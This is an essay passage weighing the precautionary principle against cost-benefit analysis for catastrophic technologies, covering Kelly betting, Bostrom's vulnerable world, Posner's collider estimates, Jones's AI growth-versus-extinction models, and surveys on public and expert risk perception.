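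By this test, nuclear power mostly falls outside the principle. A meltdown can be terrible for a region, but researchers have studied the risks at length, and the harm stays local if reactors are not too numerous. Taleb and colleagues would therefore judge reactors by comparing costs and benefits. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which nobody could then recall. In 2014, almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of American soybeans were already modified. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the argument that such crops will prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

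Taleb and colleagues show that a mistake in a modified crop could spread widely, but they don't show how it would ruin humanity. A gene can spread everywhere without being deadly. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of where precaution is needed. Taleb and colleagues could answer that a rare disaster may not have had time to occur, but then it is hard to see how any period of safe experience could be long enough to justify lifting the limits.

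Taleb and colleagues' argument about doubt is better. They argue that distrust of climate models is a reason for more caution, though people who distrust the models often conclude that they can relax. A less reliable model leaves a wider range of possible outcomes, and more of that range lies beyond the point of ruin. The same reasoning applies to AI if the most likely outcome is safe. In that case, Pinker's description of AI risk estimates as moods with decimal points is no reason to treat the risk as zero. But someone like Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, should lower his estimate if he becomes more doubtful.

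### Betting everything on a coin

Alexander makes a related argument from gambling on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone starts with $1,000 and may bet any amount at even money on a series of coin flips, with a 75 percent chance of guessing each one right. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, so a player who bets everything every time will have an average of $7,594 after five flips. But that player has only about a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five and ending with $32,000, and otherwise has nothing. The chance of winning fifty flips in a row is about one in 1.8 million.

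John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much a player should stake to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the player wins with probability p and always stakes a fraction f of current wealth, each win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate is p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), which is highest when f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.75, the best stake is half of current wealth. Wealth then grows by about 14 percent per bet in the long run, and no loss ever leaves the player with nothing.

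Alexander thinks most technologies are like the smaller bets. Leaded petrol and thalidomide went badly, but society mostly recovered, and the benefits of other inventions were far larger. Developing a technology that could destroy the world risks everything at once. If people try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, the likely result is general abundance and a few deaths in accidents. If they try ten that each have an even chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

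The even odds are only an illustration. At Alexander's own lower estimate for AI, a one in five chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten such gambles would be 11 percent. If each gamble carried a 1 percent risk, it would be 90 percent. Alexander also thinks such gambles are sometimes worth taking. He says the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he finds the idea of a world that never tries AI depressing. His argument supports being much more reluctant to risk extinction than to take ordinary risks, but it doesn't establish how reluctant to be.

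The mathematics also supports less than the story suggests. Staking half is best for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. A player who valued every extra dollar equally would maximize expected value by staking everything on every flip. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a player with logarithmic utility already regards losing everything as infinitely bad. Applying this utility to extinction comes close to assuming what Alexander wants to prove. His defenders can reply that over enough flips a Kelly player almost certainly ends up richer than someone who keeps to any other fraction, whatever either of them values. But this argument requires many flips, and people may build superhuman AI only once.

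The rule also requires a stake that the player can divide. AI research looks divisible, since companies release one model at a time and can study the results before they train the next. Kelly would then advise continuing in modest steps while things go well. But this works only if a failed step loses only part of the stake. If one model could kill everyone, running it risks all of humanity, even if it is only a small advance on the last model.

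Unlike walking away from a casino, refusing a technology is a gamble, because humanity faces other dangers that the technology might reduce. In an invented example, the chance of extinction from pandemics, war and other causes is 10 percent without advanced AI. AI would cut this to 1 percent, but might itself cause extinction first. Humanity is then safer with AI only if AI's own risk is below about 9 percent, so even someone who cares only about avoiding ruin has to compare probabilities.

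### Easy nukes

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment that challenges the view that every beneficial technology should be developed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn mostly good or mixed balls, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

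*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in today's money. Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." He asks what would have happened if physicists of the 1930s or 1940s had found an easy way to make such weapons from common materials. Governments could not have kept the materials from everyone. Most people would never have used the weapon, but a few would have, and those few could have destroyed city after city.

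Nobody planned that luck, because physicists studied the atom before they could know whether it would yield a bomb that only a state could build or one that anybody could. Even in 1945, Admiral William Leahy, America's most senior military officer and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said the bomb would never go off. A rule of developing everything beneficial until someone shows harm would have let the research go ahead in either case. If anybody could have built the bomb, people would have learned of the danger and how to cause it at the same time.

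The example is a problem for precaution too. In 1930 nobody had a credible account of a bomb that could destroy a city, so Gardiner's rule, which requires a realistic threat, would also have allowed the research. Only a broad ban on basic physics would have stopped it, and such a ban would have deprived the world of medical scanners and much else.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. At present the police can't reliably stop individuals before they act, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true. Nielsen considers the question open, but it has made him doubt his old belief that scientists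 should always pursue basic research aggressively, with limits only on plainly harmful applications. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where nobody has ever seen a fire. The inhabitants would find the idea of a fire consuming the whole surface absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computers, and says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. That worry is a good reason not to adopt worldwide surveillance, one of the remedies Bostrom considers, on the basis of a thought experiment. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's milder proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example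 by refusing to work on bioweapons and improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks.

### When every option is risky

The alternative to a risky technology is often risky too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) therefore rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks "leads in no direction at all". A ban on every step that might harm health or the environment would forbid acting, regulating strictly and anything in between, because each creates some risk. A government that bans nuclear reactors may burn more coal. Banning modified crops may keep cheap nutrition from hungry people, and requiring more tests of a new drug makes patients wait longer for treatment.

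Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the precautionary principle only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, assume that nature is kind, and notice the dangers that come easily to mind. Some also stand to gain from considering only some of the risks. European farmers, for example, have invoked precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops, as Andreessen would expect.

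The best reply is to give up the strong version of the principle and keep it for catastrophes. The ordinary harms of a precaution would then no longer block a decision. A ban on reactors would still be hard to justify, but a government could forbid experiments that make dangerous viruses more contagious, even if the ban slowed some useful research. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Four years later he went further, finding strong protective measures reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions ("well, so be it"), and he includes AI among his examples.

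Restricting the principle removes the paralysis only when at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe. Some supporters of the virus experiments say the work helps people prepare for a natural pandemic, which could also be catastrophic. Andreessen fears Chinese dominance if America slows its work on AI, and other people hope AI will prevent extinction from some other cause. If officials had to avoid every option that might end in catastrophe, they would again have none left. They can compare how likely or how bad the catastrophes are, but then they no longer give any of them automatic priority.

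## The case for weighing benefits and disputed risks together

People who hold the weighing view adjust both benefits and possible catastrophes for their probability and give neither automatic priority. They count harms that haven't been proven. They don't treat extinction as infinitely bad, so they think some risks of it can be worth taking.

Suppose a new technology would save 1 million lives but might cause a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The *break-even probability*, the chance of catastrophe at which expected harm equals expected benefit, is 1 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8,000. If the true chance is 1 in 80,000, the technology would cause 100,000 expected deaths and is well worth having, but if the chance is 1 in 800, it would cause 10 million and is not worth having.

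To make this choice, we need to know only whether the probability is above or below 1 in 8,000. The threshold rises with the benefit, so a technology that saved 100 million lives would be worth a risk of up to 1 in 80.

### When experts disagree

Now suppose that optimists put the risk at zero and pessimists put it at 10 percent. If someone who is unsure which camp is right gives the pessimists a 1 in 800 chance, the average risk is 1/800 × 10 percent, or 1 in 8,000, which is the break-even point. To go ahead, a person therefore has to be almost 99.9 percent sure that the optimists are right. At even odds, the average risk is 5 percent, which means 400 million expected deaths against 1 million lives saved.

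Disagreement among experts about a danger lowers the estimated risk, in the last case from 10 percent to 5, but the estimate would reach zero only if the pessimists had no chance of being right. People sometimes ignore a danger until the experts agree, which treats the risk as zero until then.

Averaging can give a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number. If a third camp says that catastrophe is certain, a 1 in 8,000 chance that they are right is enough to stop the technology. The weights don't have to be equal, and a crank may deserve less than 1 in 8,000. It is harder to give so little weight to a large group of informed people, such as the many AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues who put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more, but AI may also save far more than 1 million lives.

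### Posner's collider

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, applies this kind of reasoning to real dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He converts rare disasters into yearly averages. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or an average of 2,500 a year. Officials can compare this figure with the yearly cost of sirens and evacuation plans. Posner values lives by what people pay to avoid small risks. A person who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values his life at $7 million.

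Posner's most contested example is a particle collider that opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Physicists had considered whether its collisions might create a *strangelet*, a speck of exotic matter that converts whatever it touches and could shrink the earth to a ball about 100 metres across. Posner gives his calculation in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run. He makes a "wild guess" that its research is worth $250 million a year, values the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, and puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected harm is then $60 million a year. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson (2007) uses these figures to calculate the collider's net value over ten years. It is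 worth about $400 million more than it costs if the risk is left out, but about $100 million less if the risk is included.

On these figures the break-even probability is about 1 in 12 million a year, so Posner's guess is only just high enough for the risk to outweigh the collider's benefits. He chose a number between two upper limits that teams of physicists had published, roughly 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million a year. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that such limits are not estimates. The teams calculated the limits from the survival of the moon and the observed rate of exploding stars. That evidence rules out a larger risk but is consistent with zero risk.

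Harvard's experimental physicists unanimously rejected Posner's figures when a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked about them. One of the physicists, Gary Feldman, said that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk isn't zero. But people who aren't sure the risk is zero can still average the possible risks. If someone is 99 percent confident that the risk is zero and gives the other 1 percent to a risk of 1 in 5 million, the average is 1 in 500 million. This is far below break-even, so the collider should run.

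This result depends on Posner's strange decision to cut the value of a life about a hundredfold, to $50,000, when the chance of death is below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner reaches $600 trillion by doubling the world's population of 6 billion to allow for future lives, then multiplying by $50,000. At $5 million a life, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 1.2 billion, and someone who was 99 percent sure the physicists were right would have to keep the collider closed.

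Kent measures the risk in expected deaths, which avoids the problem of putting it in money. One team put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million over ten years and called that limit safe and stringent, but it allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious limit allows 60,000. Kent calculates that a collider would need a yearly risk below about 1 in a million billion to meet the standards that already govern radiation, even without counting future generations.

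### Other dangers and later generations

A technology may also protect people from other catastrophes. If the technology that saves 1 million lives also lowers the chance that a pandemic kills everyone by 1 in 8,000, it saves another 1 million lives in expectation, and the break-even probability doubles to 1 in 4,000.

Counting future people, however, usually favors caution. If extinction would also prevent the births of 80 billion people, and their lives count equally, the loss is 88 billion lives and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 88,000. With trillions of future people, that probability becomes so small that almost no benefit to people alive today could justify a risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They argue that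 governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent, five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI, then stops and keeps the living standard it has reached.

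Another year of AI is worth it as long as g ≥ δ × v, where g is the growth from that year, δ is the chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In America a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The expected loss from the first year of AI is therefore 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10 percent. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while they would still lose everything by dying. They should stop using AI when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

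How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Then v reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. In the model, accepting that risk is the best choice. If γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7 on a scale where death scores 0 and a year of average American life scores 6. The best choice is then to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

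The answer also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If δ is 2 percent, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption to gain 10 percent, and society should never start. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

In a richer model, he avoids having to choose one by calculating the highest risk worth taking. AI in this model brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and people may live twice as long.

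| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. It raises the value of life from 6 to 7 on the scale, so it could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything, about 14 percent. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would have delivered half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

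Longer lives change the answer much more because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, and years of life are also what people lose if AI kills them. So two people who both put the risk from AI at 10 percent and agree that γ is 2 should still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects AI to double lifespans.

Giving the future more weight widens this split. In one such case, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they double. The 91 percent figure is hard to accept, and it arises partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a permanently larger population. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but notes that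 many people's instincts differ.

### Guarded and unguarded development

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, although the choice is seldom between building a technology at once and never building it. Suppose, in the example of the 1 million lives, that a safeguard would halve the risk of catastrophe but slow the technology's spread, so that it saves only 900,000 people. If the original risk is 1 in 40,000, halving it saves an expected 100,000 of 8 billion lives, which equals the number lost to the slower spread. The safeguard is therefore worth having at any higher risk. It also makes the technology worth building up to an original risk of about 1 in 4,400, nearly twice the limit without it, which gives people who want the benefits a reason to want the safeguard too.

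A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), estimates how much to spend on such protection. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of national output per person. Under most of the assumptions Jones tries, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting the benefits to future generations. In a draft of the paper, Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

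In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab that at full speed uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent to research safety, and the rest to serve customers. After 18 months, it has AI that outperforms the best human experts. If a regulator instead moves some of the customers' computing power to safety research, most of it early, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that time. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed falls to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent.

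Gan assumes these starting risks and hasn't measured how well safety research works, so the results are only as reliable as those assumptions. But they suggest that people can agree on a safeguard even when their estimates of the danger differ threefold. Even someone who gave Gan's milder case a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and otherwise saw no risk, would expect the safeguard to lower the risk by about 1 in 900, or 9 million expected deaths. Slowing development differs from adding safeguards. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous.

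### Three rules for the same choice

Expected value requires a weight for each camp, but maximin and *minimax regret* do not. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Someone who follows minimax regret works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The rules can give different answers when the danger is close to break-even. Suppose the pessimists now put the risk at 1 in 5,000, which means 1.6 million expected deaths. The table shows expected lives saved minus expected deaths, in millions.

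| Option | Optimists right | Pessimists right | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Expected value favours building at even odds, and would do so as long as the pessimists had less than a 62.5 percent chance of being right. Maximin favours not building. Minimax regret favours building, because the maximum regret is 0.6 million lives for building and 1 million for not building.

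Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a shortcut for minimax regret, using the example of a doctor who doesn't know how likely a patient is to be ill. The doctor compares the midpoint between the lowest and highest believable probabilities with the break-even point. In the table, the midpoint between zero and 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 10,000, which is below the break-even point of 1 in 8,000, so the choice under minimax regret is to build. If the pessimists say 10 percent, the midpoint is 5 percent, which is far above the break-even point, so the choice is to reject the technology. Only the two extremes matter, so one alarming estimate can decide the result if people accept it as believable.

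Minimax regret also depends on how someone describes the unknown. In the table, the unknown is which camp is right. If the columns were instead "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", building could lead to a regret of 8 billion lives, and the rule would reject the technology however small the risk. When the safeguard is available, the rules all lead to the same choice. Building with the safeguard yields 0.9 million lives if the optimists are right and 0.1 million if the pessimists are, so it has the best worst case, the smallest maximum regret and, at even odds, the highest average.

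### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that someone has listed what could happen. The economists Dominitz and Manski add a catch-all for outcomes nobody has thought of. They give each listed possibility, and the catch-all, a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. The weights aren't probabilities and needn't add up to one. Nobody can know how well an option would do in an unlisted outcome, so they assume only lower and upper limits on how much better the safe option would do than the risky one.

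Suppose both camps' views get a weight of 1 and the catch-all for surprises gets 0.1. In the version of the method that resembles expected value, building leads by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 million lives in the listed cases. Precaution follows if refusing to build would do at least 4 million lives better in every surprise, since 0.1 × 4 million cancels that lead. Under minimax regret, it is enough that refusing *could* do 10 million lives better in some surprise, as long as no surprise could favour building by more. Weighted by 0.1, the regret from building then equals the 1 million lives that refusing might fail to save.

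Unknown outcomes support precaution only if we assume that surprises will mostly go against the new technology, and by enough to matter. If surprises could strongly favour either side, the first version may give no answer. Hans Jonas would accept the assumption, because he thought large undertakings had more ways to fail than to succeed. But some surprises are beneficial, such as the discovery of X-rays, which doctors were using within months. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to weight the catch-all, and they plan to study whether anyone can do so in practice.

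### Invented numbers

The main objection to the weighing view is that people make up the inputs. In *Invading the Moon*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2004) quotes a satirist's mock proof that America should blow up the moon. An attack by moon men has an expected cost of 1,500, while blowing up the moon costs only 1,000, made up of 200 for using up the world's nuclear weapons and 800 for the falling wreckage. Healy remarks that Posner uses much the same method. Parson makes the point more soberly, noting that small, defensible changes to the figures reverse the verdict on the collider.

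Defenders of weighing reply that every choice implies an estimate of the risk. Anyone who builds the technology in the example, and who counts all lives equally, is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8,000, and refusing to calculate only hides that figure. Arthur Compton, a leader of America's wartime atomic project, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first bomb test if the chance of destroying life on earth had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation that would support such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up. With about 2.3 billion people alive, the threshold implied that the test was worth up to 7,000 expected deaths, which people could have debated if they had known about it.

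Posner uses the same idea to examine public spending. If a government spends C to prevent a loss of L, it is acting roughly as if the probability of that loss were C divided by L. When he wrote, America was spending about $2 billion a year on defence against biological terrorism. He valued the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, so the implied probability was 1 in 500,000 a year, which seemed too low to him. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objects that he should have counted intelligence, military and medical spending too, and guesses that the implied probability would then be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Those probabilities would require spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about twice America's military budget at the time.

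Posner admits that the method gives only a clue. A government may be right to spend nothing on a terrible danger if no amount of money would reduce it. People also don't always refuse a technology because of how likely they think the danger is. Someone who agrees with Jonas that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence could reject a technology even while thinking the danger very unlikely.

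Rough numbers are most useful when the gap between them is very wide. Posner found that America was spending about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. That amount implied that the chance of a strike killing 1.5 billion people was about 1 in 750 million a year, while the estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000. Even if the inputs were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the government would still be spending too little, provided that more money would help. Parson accepts this conclusion, but he doesn't think numbers can settle the case of the collider. He expects people in that case to choose between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge first, and to find the figures afterwards.

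## Do fears of new technology come from ignorance?

If Parson is right that people take a side before they look at the figures, something other than the figures must lead them to that side. Supporters of a technology often assume that people turn against it out of ignorance, an explanation called the deficit model. Even if this explanation is true, it doesn't show whether a reactor will melt down.

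The theory that fear comes from ignorance matters more when someone offers the fear itself as evidence of danger. Suppose the residents of a town would have an 80 percent chance of objecting to a planned reactor if its design were dangerous, and a 70 percent chance if it were safe, because most of them dislike anything nuclear. Their objection multiplies the odds of danger by 80/70, or about 1.14, which raises an initial estimate of 10 percent to about 11 percent. If the objection instead comes from engineers who have inspected the plans, and who would object to 80 percent of dangerous designs but only 10 percent of safe ones, the odds rise eightfold and the estimate goes from 10 percent to about 47 percent.

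A fear that comes from ignorance can be almost worthless as evidence of danger, but it would be evidence of safety only if uninformed people feared safe designs more than dangerous ones. Uninformed enthusiasm is equally poor evidence. In the 1920s some Americans drank radium water as a tonic, and few of them knew what radiation does to bone.

### Knowledge and attitudes in 144 countries

Researchers have tested the deficit model for about forty years by asking people what they know about science and what they think of it. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, nearly all of them rich or middle-income democracies. They found that people who knew more scientific facts thought slightly better of science. The correlation varied little between cultures but a good deal more between fields of science. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024),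 Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues extended the test to most of the world, using a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. In every country except Morocco, people who knew most about science had a better opinion of it than people who knew least.

The correlation between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it is nearly universal but small. After allowing for age, sex, income, schooling and differences between countries, Sturgis and colleagues find that a rise of one standard deviation in knowledge goes with a rise of 0.158 standard deviations in attitude, close to the 0.14 they take from Allum's study. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Squaring 0.158 gives roughly the share of the variation in attitudes that goes with knowledge, which is 2.5 percent, or about 4 percent without those allowances. If knowledge and attitudes both follow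 a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.158 means that about 55 percent of the better-informed half of the population has an above-average opinion of science, compared with 45 percent of the other half.

The measure of knowledge was crude because it relied on survey questions designed for other purposes. Interviewers asked people whether studying diseases is part of science, how well they had understood a definition of science that had just been read to them, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. Hungary scored 69 percent and Vietnam 1 percent, although Vietnamese 15-year-olds beat the average for rich countries in the international PISA science test of 2015. Sturgis and colleagues argue that better questions would probably have shown a stronger correlation, because random measurement errors tend to weaken correlations. But even if the true coefficient were twice as large, knowledge would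 be associated with only about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes.

The interviewers asked whether scientists' work benefits people and whether science and technology will improve life for the next generation. They didn't ask about any particular danger, which is a bigger problem for the deficit model, because someone can say yes to both questions and still not want to live next to a chemical plant.

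The survey also can't show that knowledge improves people's opinion of science, as Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge, because people who already like science may read more about it. If knowledge were the cause, teaching people about a technology should make them like it more, but experiments testing this have given mixed results at best. The correlation also seems to depend on where people live. In the 1990s, Martin Bauer and colleagues found that it was weakest in Europe's most advanced economies. They suggested that people there take science for granted and start to ask whether research is ethical and who benefits.

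### Confident opponents

The deficit model fits opposition to genetically modified food better. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested a representative sample of American adults on science and genetics, and asked them how well they understood genetically modified food. The strongest opponents knew the least but thought they knew the most. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

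Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, suggest that these opponents fear or distrust something they believe they know. They don't seem to be afraid of the unknown. For example, someone who thinks that only modified tomatoes contain genes might also think that eating one could transfer the genes to them. More general science lessons might not help much if nobody corrects that belief.

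Fonseca and colleagues also examined strong supporters, whom Fernbach's team had grouped with people who were merely unopposed. They asked 2,051 British adults whether people greatly exaggerate the benefits of modern genetic science, and whether those in charge can't be trusted to act in society's interests. People with strong views either way were more confident than those in the middle that they understood the science. Everyone then answered twelve textbook questions, and only the strongest supporters did well enough to justify their confidence.

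Only 47 people held the most negative views on the question about trust, and only 29 on the question about exaggeration. To check whether these small groups had distorted the result, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples with equal numbers from every group, and the pattern appeared in at least 99 percent of them. But people's attitudes account for only 7 to 9 percent of the variation in their confidence. Neither question was about danger, so a geneticist who opposes editing human embryos might well agree with both criticisms.

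Strong opponents of modified food are often wrong about genetics, so their opposition is weak evidence that the food is harmful. Other people oppose modified crops for reasons that a genetics test doesn't measure. Taleb and colleagues, for example, worry about errors that spread, and the fact that ordinary tomatoes have genes doesn't refute that concern.

### When knowledge raises concern

Sturgis and colleagues also cite studies in which better-informed people were more worried. In 2012, Michael Cacciatore and colleagues found that people who knew more about the science behind biofuels, which are made from crops and other plants, thought they were riskier. One plausible reason is that growing fuel can use up land that would otherwise produce food or hold forest. People who have heard only that biofuels are green may easily miss this danger.

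Knowledge can also divide people. In some of the studies that Sturgis and colleagues cite, people who knew more were more likely to support a technology overall, but among conservatives or religious people, knowledge made no difference or went with less support. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that the Americans who were best at science and numbers were the most divided over the dangers of climate change, and tended to agree with people who shared their cultural values. If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, this group should have been the least divided.

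Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, when researchers surveyed their opinions of it. Besley (2010) reviewed the results in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*. In yearly telephone surveys between 2006 and 2009, 37 to 49 percent of Americans said they had heard nothing about it. About half the people in surveys of this kind had no opinion, and most of the others expected more benefit than harm. If ignorance caused fear, many of those who had heard nothing should have been afraid.

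People who had heard more about nanotechnology were slightly more favourable towards it, as the deficit model predicts. But the scientists who worked on it expected large benefits and also worried about its effects on health and the environment, perhaps more than the public did. This isn't surprising, since a person has to know something about how tiny particles behave in the lungs to worry about inhaling them.

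Besley also looked at studies that compared several possible influences at once. Trust in scientists, companies or regulators mattered in many of them, as did religion and people's general view of science. In one experiment, some people who were given a few paragraphs of basic information moved from having no opinion to expecting more benefit than harm. This shift was more common among men, Republicans and people with more than a high school education. Another experiment suggested that new information mostly prompts people to apply the cultural outlook they already have.

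Relying on trust is sensible when you can't inspect a technology yourself. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected a ban on selling the sheep to last three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind radioactive caesium. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, grass could still take up the caesium, and the last restrictions didn't end until 2012. Although the farmers knew less physics than the scientists, they knew their own land better, and the mistake gave them a good reason to doubt the next assurance.

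### What people mean by risk

Experts and the public can also disagree without either being ignorant, because they mean different things by "risk". In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth, below swimming and bicycles.

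When Slovic's team asked both lay groups to estimate how many deaths each item caused in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all. So their fear didn't come from thinking that reactors were already killing a lot of people. They were worried about an exceptionally bad year, when they believed an accident could kill a huge number. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, while lay people's rankings depended more on whether a danger could cause a catastrophe, whether the people exposed to it had any control, and whether it threatened later generations.

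In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out. Suppose one machine kills one person every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once. Each causes one death a year on average. A town of 1,000 people could understand these numbers and still prefer the first machine, because the second could kill everyone in the town at once.

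Slovic's work shows that pointing out how few people die in reactor accidents each year isn't enough to prove the public ignorant, because the lay groups already believed the number was low. It doesn't show that the public was right about reactors. People can be wrong about how many deaths the worst accident would cause or how often one would happen. Some of what frightens people also has little to do with harm. Slovic found that people fear a danger more when it is new, although an old danger such as coal smoke can be far worse.

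### AI experts and the literature on AI risk

Some people have reversed the deficit model for AI, suggesting that the experts who aren't worried are the ignorant ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 percent (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety.

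Field found two clusters of belief among experts. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The first group knew less about ideas from AI safety research. One of these ideas is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. But only about 25 respondents knew the idea that well, so the 15 percent is about four people.

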